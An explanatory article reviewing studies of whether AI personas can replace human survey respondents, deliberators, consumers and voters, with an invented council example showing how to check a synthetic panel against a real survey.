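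The Pew Research Center also tested synthetic samples made of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these samples estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and, like the Korean personas, made some opinions look nearly universal.

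Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics such as health, crime and work. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated the differences between groups or shrank them, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about people's own lives, such as access to services, they erased differences that the surveys had found. So an organisation can't correct simulated answers by shrinking every gap between groups.

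Ratto's comparison also shows that the personas' group labels were of little use. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's overall average would have been. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This weakens the case for simulating people who rarely come to hearings, such as night cleaners, because they often belong to the groups that models represent worst.

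### Debates in which nobody needs to listen

Some organisations want to know how opinion would change if people heard the arguments. To test whether personas can show this, Jang and colleagues put them in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Over three rounds, each persona received everything the others had written and added a short contribution. After each round, each persona privately chose a side.

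The debates looked lively and reasonable. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. Two AI models from other companies scored the contributions by standards that researchers apply to human debates, such as whether speakers give reasons, show respect and respond to one another. The score for responding to others rose from 0.70 to 0.94 out of 1 over the three rounds.

The researchers then ran a "sealed monologue," in which the same personas wrote the same number of contributions but each could see only its own. In five of the six models, the groups ended up divided in nearly the same way as after a debate. Much of the change in opinion therefore didn't depend on what the other personas wrote. Asking GPT-6-sol's personas the question again, without any discussion, changed 16% of their answers. Beyond random variation, the other personas' influence amounted to about a third of a persona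 per group of six.

The quality scores did not reveal this. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates for quality of reasons, concern for the common good and respect. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored higher for respect and for responding to others than debates in which someone did. A persona can answer an opponent's point politely and at length whether or not the point affects its position, so the scores measured how the debates read. They were also rather unreliable, since two Korean speakers who scored some of the same contributions agreed only weakly about the quality of the reasons.

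Small changes to the prompt had a much larger effect on whether personas switched sides than the other speakers did. Hardly any of GPT-6-sol's personas switched when the prompt included a one-line reminder of the side they had started on.

Jang and colleagues compared AI personas with a citizens' panel that South Korea convened in 2017 to deliberate on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. The researchers built 498 personas from records of the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

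Before receiving any information, 29% to 89% of the personas wanted to resume, depending on the model. Reading a summary of both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, whereas studying the arguments had slightly raised it on the real panel. After the debates, most personas in all six models opposed the reactors. Sealed monologues again produced similar results. All six models gave the panel's real recommendation correctly when asked directly, but having this information did not help them simulate the debate.

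The personas did better at identifying which group was more in favour of the reactors. When real groups differed by more than five points at the start, the models usually got this right. This may be because the profiles included people's political parties, which the eight-question study did not use. But the models' estimates of support within each group were out by 10 to 32 points on average.

The researchers also gave the personas an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. In every model, fewer personas switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When the prompt presented it as the persona's own last contribution, 81 to 93% switched. So a persona in a debate may be influenced mainly by what the model has already written for it.

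The comparison with the real panel has limits. Three short rounds are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. The panel's average stayed steady, but some members may have changed their minds in opposite directions, and the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) could track individuals' opinions. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their opinion again. The researchers had six models predict the new opinions from each person's demographic details, personality, familiarity with the topic and original opinion.

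When given the original opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in either direction, and their predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. That is partly because many people didn't change their minds, so a model could do quite well by repeating the original opinion. When the models also had to predict the original opinion, all six failed. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

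The models also changed opinions too often and by too little, gave too many neutral answers, and failed to identify which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation with several rounds may drift from realistic opinions even if it starts with real ones, because each round begins with the previous round's errors. A council that simulated an evening's discussion between the café owners and the hardware seller would have this problem in addition to unreliable starting opinions.

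### Better results with products

Personas have come much closer to real people when companies use them to compare products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys, with 9,300 responses in total, in which American consumers had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The researchers, who work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions and the respondents' demographic details.

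When asked for a number, the models usually gave a 3, while real people mostly chose 4 or 5. So the researchers had each persona describe its reaction in words. Software then compared the reaction with five reference statements, one for each rating, and gave more weight to the ratings whose statements were closest in meaning. The similarity between GPT-4o's spread of ratings and real people's rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical.

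The study's best-known result is that the personas reached 90% of human reliability. This doesn't mean that they predicted 90% of people's answers, or 90% of purchases. The researchers first split the real respondents to each survey into two random halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed about which products were more appealing. They then calculated how closely the personas agreed with real people, and divided:

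share of human reliability = correlation between personas and people ÷ correlation between two halves of the people

In a made-up example, if the two halves correlate at 0.80 and the personas correlate with people at 0.72, the score is 90%. Dividing is fair because personas can't be expected to agree with a group of people better than a similar group of people does. But the score can then be high even when the human ratings are unreliable. The average ratings of the 57 products were all close to 4.0, so the real differences between products were small.

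In a further experiment, the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts. The spread of its ratings became very realistic, with a similarity of 0.91, and the average matched the real one. But the share of human reliability fell from 92% to about 50%, because the model now rated nearly everything highly and hardly distinguished between products. When they asked GPT-4o directly for a number, its ratings looked nothing like people's but ranked the products fairly well, at about 80%. A manager who chose the method with the most realistic ratings would have picked the one that ranked products worst.

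The models also beat a conventional statistical model, which reached 65% after being trained on half of the surveys. They must therefore have used information in the product descriptions beyond the broad categories available to the statistical model.

*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) gives reasons for caution about using the method elsewhere: the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and nobody checked whether people bought the products. It also describes a study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions in which synthetic and real consumers' brand choices agreed about 79% of the time, but the synthetic consumers were too positive about brands and too similar to one another.

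Chen and colleagues also asked for the probability of each possible answer instead of a single answer, and most of the models then came close to the overall spread of opinion in both surveys. A model may therefore be able to estimate roughly how a population divides even if it is bad at playing the people in it.

Ranking products may be easier than representing groups because the differences between products appear in text available to the model. A persona's dislike of a high price doesn't depend on who she is. But to represent hardware sellers, a model has to capture how they differ from other people looking at the same plan. This suggests the officer would do better to ask simulated traders which of three delivery schemes they prefer than how many of them oppose the closure, though the studies of personal care products don't show that this works for street plans.

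### Simulated voters and a real election

Elections offer an unusually clear test if the forecasts are made before the results are known. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts, completed five weeks before election day, for 14 competitive US Senate races. Verasight created 1,000 personas for each state and used GPT-6-sol to estimate how each persona would vote. It then compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same date and with preliminary results.

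| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

(The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic polls do badly. It also built the simulation it tested, and another company might have built a better one. Still, its figures don't show the synthetic polls doing much worse. The two methods differed by one winner, and both leaned the same way. The synthetic polls also relied on real data, because Verasight adjusted its personas to match the 2024 election result and Pew's survey figures on party identification.

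The personas usually got the direction of differences between voter groups right, but made the differences too small. They did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Those are often the people a campaign most needs to understand, because their votes are harder to predict from their party.

AI personas match real poll results more closely on familiar political questions than on unfamiliar ones. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports tests of a system called THESEUS, which came within about two points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and on which party people would vote for. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but it can't correct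 a mistake that the model repeats for every persona.

These results broadly support the conditions that Novelli and colleagues set in *Fake Plastic Voters* for political parties using personas. They accept using personas to compare draft messages, a low-stakes task that resembles ranking products. The errors for independents and non-voters show why higher-stakes uses need real voter data, and the sealed monologues are a good reason not to use personas to observe how political views form.

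### Checking a panel against a survey

An organisation can test a panel of personas in the same way before relying on it. Suppose the council asks 200 traders in the town, 50 from each of four kinds of business, whether they support the closure. It then asks 200 personas, also 50 of each kind, the same question. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of business | Traders in favour | Personas in favour | Gap |
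|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés and restaurants | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Clothes and gift shops | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Hairdressers and other services | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Shops selling heavy goods | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| All | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

The overall gap is zero, but the average gap for the four kinds of business is 20 points. A supplier who reported only the overall figure could call the panel perfect. A survey of 50 people is imprecise, so even a panel that matched the true shares exactly would miss these figures by five or six points on average. The 20-point gap is far larger than that, and larger than the 7.5-point average gap that comes from ignoring the personas and assuming that 45% of every kind of business is in favour.

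To check the spread within each group, the officer can calculate how often two of its members would give the same answer. If s is the share in favour, the chance is:

s² + (1 − s)²

Two real café owners would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two simulated ones about 91% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Across all four kinds of business, two traders of the same kind would agree about 52% of the time and two personas about 72%, so the panel makes traders look more united than they are. For yes-or-no answers, the rate of agreement can be calculated from the percentages, but for longer questionnaires, comparing pairs of respondents can reveal sameness that the percentages don't show, as it did among the Korean personas.

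Four kinds of business make six pairs, and the personas put five of those pairs in the same order as the survey. Their one error is to make service businesses keener on the closure than clothes shops. The survey difference between those two is only five points, and with 50 traders of each kind the margin of error on a difference is about 19 points, so this mistake means little. The personas also get the extremes right, with cafés the keenest and heavy-goods shops the least keen, but they turn a real difference of 25 points into one of 90. An officer could rely on them to decide whom to talk to about deliveries, but would be wrong about a third of heavy-goods shops if they concluded that practically all of them oppose the closure.

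Finally, the officer needs to know how accurate the panel is on questions whose results its builder hasn't seen. Suppose the council gives the builder the results for eight of the survey's 12 questions and keeps back the other four. The builder adjusts the prompts until the personas' overall figures for the eight are four points out on average. On the other four, the personas are 3, 9, 20 and 28 points out, an average of 15. That 15-point average is a better guide to the error on the next question than the four-point one. The range matters as much as the average, because the officer couldn't tell from the personas' answers whether the next error would be 3 points or 28.

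All this requires a real survey, the expense the personas were supposed to save. The check is worth its cost if the council means to use the panel for many similar questions and the sealed results are good enough to justify doing so. If the council only wants to know what traders think of this closure, it already has the answer from the survey.
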